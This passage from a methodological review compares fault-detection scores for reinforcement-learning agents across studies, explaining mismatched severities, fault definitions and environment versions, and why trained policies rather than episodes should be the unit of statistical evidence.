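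RIQN did badly when Haider and colleagues ran it on their own faults. It averaged about 0.53 on severe faults, with scores from 0.42 to 0.67 across the four tasks, whereas Danesh and Fern reported an average of 0.83 on dynamics faults in 2021. Part of the drop comes from the start-of-episode effect that lowered most scores in the 2023 test. RIQN averaged only 0.40 on minor faults, and correcting for this as before raises its severe-fault average to about 0.63.

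The remaining gap of 0.20 has several possible causes. The two groups used different faults, and only CartPole and HalfCheetah appear in both sets of environments. Haider and colleagues fitted each detector on 45 episodes, which may be too few for a recurrent network, whereas Danesh and Fern worked with 10,000 normal trajectories per environment.

RIQN's strengths and weaknesses are more consistent across studies than its scores. In its original paper, it did better on sensor faults than on dynamics faults. Zollicoffer and colleagues, working with images, measured 0.91 to 0.97 on noise and 0.55 on altered damping or friction. The low 2023 scores on changed physics fit this pattern. RIQN predicts readings without using the agent's actions, which plausibly explains why three groups found it weaker on physics than on noise.

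### Why the figures are not like for like

Two papers by the same three researchers report very different scores for the same detector and fault, but one score is for a single severity and the other is an average. On LunarLander with dynamics scaling, PEDM scored 0.927 at a severity of 0.8 in OOD-RL-Bench, and averaged 0.790 over five severities in the later preprint. Mittag and colleagues also ran PEDM at five settings in OOD-RL-Bench, and those scores average 0.791.

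This near-perfect match is partly a coincidence, because the researchers chose the five strengths differently in each paper. The later test also used ten new landers and made them take a random action on 5% of steps. The match is reassuring, but only the 0.927 would mislead a reader comparing the two papers' main tables.

Faults with the same name can differ between papers. In OOD-RL-Bench, action-conditioned dynamics multiplies the lander's movements by $1+1.5\sigma$ whenever the main engine fires. In the later preprint, it multiplies them by $1-0.8\sigma$. At a severity of $\sigma=0.8$, movements are 2.2 times their normal size in OOD-RL-Bench and 0.36 times in the preprint. The description of the regime switch also changed. OOD-RL-Bench multiplies the variance of each reading by $1+2\sigma$, and the preprint multiplies it by the square of that factor. This may only correct the wording,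 because multiplying the standard deviation by $1+2\sigma$ multiplies the variance by its square.

The same environment name can also refer to different versions. HalfCheetah's state has 23 numbers in PEDM's own paper and 17 in the 2026 test. PEDM scored 0.93 on the first version and 0.969 on the second, but these scores are hard to compare because the first test changed the physics or the actions, while three of the second test's four faults corrupted the recorded readings.

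### Why the trained policy is the unit of evidence

In their later preprint, Mittag and colleagues counted each policy replicate, or retrained copy of the agent, as one observation, because episodes flown by the same policy are not independent. Running more episodes therefore does not show what would happen with another policy. Suppose a detector's average score varies between policies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_P$, and between episodes of one policy with a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$. With $P$ policies and $E$ episodes for each, the variance of the overall average is

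$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{P\,E}.$$

Running more episodes per policy shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma_P=0.03$ and $\sigma_E=0.10$, the standard error is 0.031 with 200 episodes from one policy, and 0.012 with the 200 episodes split evenly across ten policies. A researcher who treated the 200 episodes from one policy as independent would calculate 0.007, less than a quarter of the true error.

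The intervals in the later preprint give a rough idea of how much real policies vary. Multiplying the standard error implied by an interval over ten policies by $\sqrt{10}$ estimates the standard deviation between policies, including the noise from each policy's test episodes:

| Detector and test | Average AUROC | 95% interval | Estimated standard deviation between policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, Acrobot, shared faults | 0.904 | 0.901 to 0.906 | 0.004 |
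| PEDM, LunarLander, shared faults | 0.885 | 0.873 to 0.899 | 0.021 |
| Window features, LunarLander, shared faults | 0.913 | 0.898 to 0.934 | 0.029 |
| PEDM, LunarLander, dynamics scaling | 0.790 | 0.764 to 0.821 | 0.046 |
| Kernel density, HalfCheetah, shared faults | 0.769 | 0.723 to 0.815 | 0.074 |

Testing one policy might be enough for PEDM on Acrobot, but not for kernel density on HalfCheetah, where retraining the robot could easily move the score by 0.07. PEDM's lead over the window features in OOD-RL-Bench was 0.035. If the two detectors' scores varied independently between landers, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a single lander couldn't establish that lead. The real standard deviation is probably smaller, because an unusual lander is likely to shift both scores in the same direction.

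Mittag and colleagues compared detectors on the same policies by computing the difference between two detectors' scores for each policy and applying a sign-flip test. If the detectors were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. For $n$ policies there are $2^n$ patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$. This is 0.002 for ten policies, 0.06 for five and 1 for one, so a study with one policy can't reach significance on this test.

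The learned detectors had three seeds each, but DEXTER had only one fit. Its isolation forests choose their splits at random, so its scores could change with another fit. The ten policies in each environment all came from one training recipe, so the intervals don't cover agents trained by another method.

### What the released code can settle

Three of the ten studies have public code. Mittag and colleagues released the framework, the trained lander, the configuration and the results of OOD-RL-Bench, and recorded the software versions. One seed controls the environment, the data collection and the fitting of the detectors. Rerunning that release would check the calculation, but it would use the same lander, so testing whether the ranking holds requires training new ones.

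Shared code can also spread mistakes. Nasvytis and colleagues adapted the two changepoint detectors in their DEXTER study from R to Python, and Aljaafari and colleagues used that code in their own comparison. Any translation error would affect both papers, so their agreement on how badly those detectors perform would not reveal it.

Haider and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could not test PEDM on Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark because it was still proprietary. The code from Haider and colleagues is public, as is DEXTER's. Rerunning PEDM on the minor faults and reporting the ordinary, one-sided AUROC would show whether the scoring rule explains the mismatch between the PEDM and DEXTER papers.
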